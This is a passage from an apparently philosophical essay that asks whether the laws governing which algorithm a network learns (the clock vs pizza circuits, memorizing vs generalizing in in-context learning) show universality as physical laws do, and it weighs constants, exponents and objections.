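| Task diversity threshold between dMMSE and ridge | Number of tasks, their dimension | 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | A solvable model also has a threshold proportional to dimension | The threshold, for each architecture |
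| Loss-complexity formula for memorizing or generalizing | Steps, number of tasks | 4 to 4,096 tasks, mostly up to 100,000 steps, three kinds of task | Close fit on held-out points within each of 72 maps | Three for each map |

All four candidates meet Woodward's minimum requirement, because experimenters set the conditions. Zhong and colleagues drew the attention rates at random, and Woodward gives a randomizing device as an example of an intervention. Width is harder to isolate, since changing it alters several parts of the network at once.

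Some interventions reveal variables that a law leaves out. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, slowing one circuit moved the threshold without changing any variable in the loss-complexity formula. In Woodward's terms, the circuit's speed is a background condition, like the temperature of a spring. Hooke's law fails in extreme heat but still explains how the spring behaves at room temperature.

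The attention-width boundary does worst on Mitchell's test. It requires a circular embedding, which only about a third of the one-layer transformers developed. Attention and width are also not enough to determine the outcome. Even with no attention and width fixed at 256, Zhong and colleagues' networks became more pizza-like with an extra linear layer and less so when they received the embeddings side by side.

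The loss-complexity formula does better because it applies to tasks that networks solve with different circuits. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that induction heads are central to generalizing in the classification task. In the urn task, the network has a single layer and never forms induction heads, yet it also switches from generalizing to memorizing. An explanation based on induction heads would therefore not cover the urn task. The formula covers both tasks, which is the best evidence for the proposal that selection laws generalize across networks.

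A law can hold across different mechanisms and still have a lower-level explanation. The philosopher Franklin defends this view of universality in physics. For networks, that explanation would have to come from gradient descent, but Wurgaft and colleagues leave open how training carries out the tradeoff between loss and complexity.

They do state where their formula applies, as Mitchell's account requires. It applies to a network once the network's predictions are close enough to the best mixture of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. They set the cut-off by judgment, at 10% of the range between the lowest and highest error for regression and 20% for the other tasks. But researchers have to train a network to find out whether the formula applies to it.

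### The same form with different constants

None of the four candidates supports the strong version of the proposal, because each has constants that depend on the setup. The weak version is more plausible, but physicists require more than a shared formula. Water and carbon dioxide have different critical temperatures but the same exponent. If every fluid had its own exponent, the formula would still describe each of them, but their rescaled curves would not coincide.

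The task diversity threshold comes closest to this standard. It is roughly proportional to the dimension both in transformers and in the solvable model of Lu and colleagues, so the exponent is about 1 in both, even though the thresholds are far apart. However, the experiments covered only three dimensions, and the two groups defined the threshold differently.

For weight decay, even the exponents differ. By Kataria's formula, halving the weight decay makes the wait before generalization about 1.6 times as long. In Xu's experiments, reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 made the wait 2.2 times as long. This may be partly because Kataria's fit excluded runs that did not generalize in time, which were more common when weight decay was weak.

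Wurgaft and colleagues fit two exponents, α and β, and a scale factor, γ, separately for each map, which makes 216 constants for 72 maps. The exponent α sets how quickly evidence accumulates during training. If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide twice as much evidence, and if α is 0.2, they provide three times as much. Two maps with these values of α would have the same formula but would not belong to the same universality class.

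A direct test would plot each network's position between the two predictors against η, the log-odds that the formula gives for memorizing over generalizing. If the formula is right, the points from all maps should fall on the curve $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. In the published fits, the correlation between this curve and the measured positions was 0.98 or 0.99 for each kind of task. But the curve would be better evidence of universality if α and β were the same for all maps. Wurgaft and colleagues compare η to the free energy that physicists use to describe phase transitions, and suggest looking for universality in future work.

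A shared form is enough for some uses of the law. A researcher can use it to predict that training on more tasks will delay memorization, and to fill in the gaps between existing runs, but not to predict how many steps a new architecture will take to start memorizing. Hooke's law has the same limitation, since every kind of spring has its own stiffness, but an engineer can measure the stiffness with a single weight and then predict the force at other extensions. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their constants to most of the points in each map, so their results do not show whether a few low-compute runs would be enough to estimate them.

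The constants may also follow rules of their own. β declines exponentially with width, so a researcher could predict β at an untested width and then predict the whole map, keeping α and γ fixed. If that worked, researchers would no longer have to refit β for each width.

### Objections

A selection law depends on how researchers classify algorithms, which critics can call arbitrary. The boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms moves if the cut-offs change, and it disappears if both count as one algorithm. Researchers could answer this objection by stating the law in terms of a measured quantity. For example, a formula for gradient symmetricity as a function of attention rate and width needs no cut-offs. Physicists have used order parameters in a similar way. Batterman quotes Michael Fisher, who notes that order parameters can be useful even when the microscopic processes are unknown,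 as they once were for superfluid helium.

This reply removes the cut-offs, but the resulting law describes a measurement, and researchers still have to show that the measurement tracks the computation inside the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance may mainly reflect whether the two waves in each neuron have matching phases.

A second problem is that researchers often choose the axes of a phase diagram after seeing which conditions matter. Zhong and colleagues, for example, started with two networks that differed in attention and then varied attention. With enough conditions to choose from, some pair will probably separate the outcomes neatly in one set of runs.

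Choosing variables this way is a normal start to an investigation, and researchers can correct for it by making predictions before collecting new data. So far, Song and Ye's prediction about large primes and Nguyen and Reddy's predicted exponent have been confirmed, but Li and Sreedhar's predictions about how rules would rank have not.

The most serious objection is that the tasks have candidate algorithms that can be derived mathematically before training begins. Linear regression has two main candidates, and the Markov chain task has four. A formula that divides the probability among known candidates cannot predict that a network will learn something else. Networks already do so in modular addition, where many have embeddings that are not circular.

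Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula to extend easily to the four Markov chain algorithms. They also suggest that the same tradeoff could explain why some networks learn a grammar while others learn a collection of shortcuts. Ahuja and colleagues scored grammars by simplicity and fit, which is a step toward such an explanation, but they wrote the candidate grammars by hand. For a language model trained on ordinary text, researchers would first have to identify the candidates.

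Large networks could behave more regularly than small ones because of their size. Near a fluid's critical point, correlated regions grow far larger than the molecules, so most molecular details stop affecting the overall pattern. We still lack a comparable explanation for why architectural details should stop affecting selection laws in large networks. Simon and colleagues report that universal behavior has become more common as networks have grown, but practitioners have converged on similar training methods over the same period. If training conditions determine the algorithm, networks trained in similar ways should resemble one another even if small changes in those conditions would matter a great deal.
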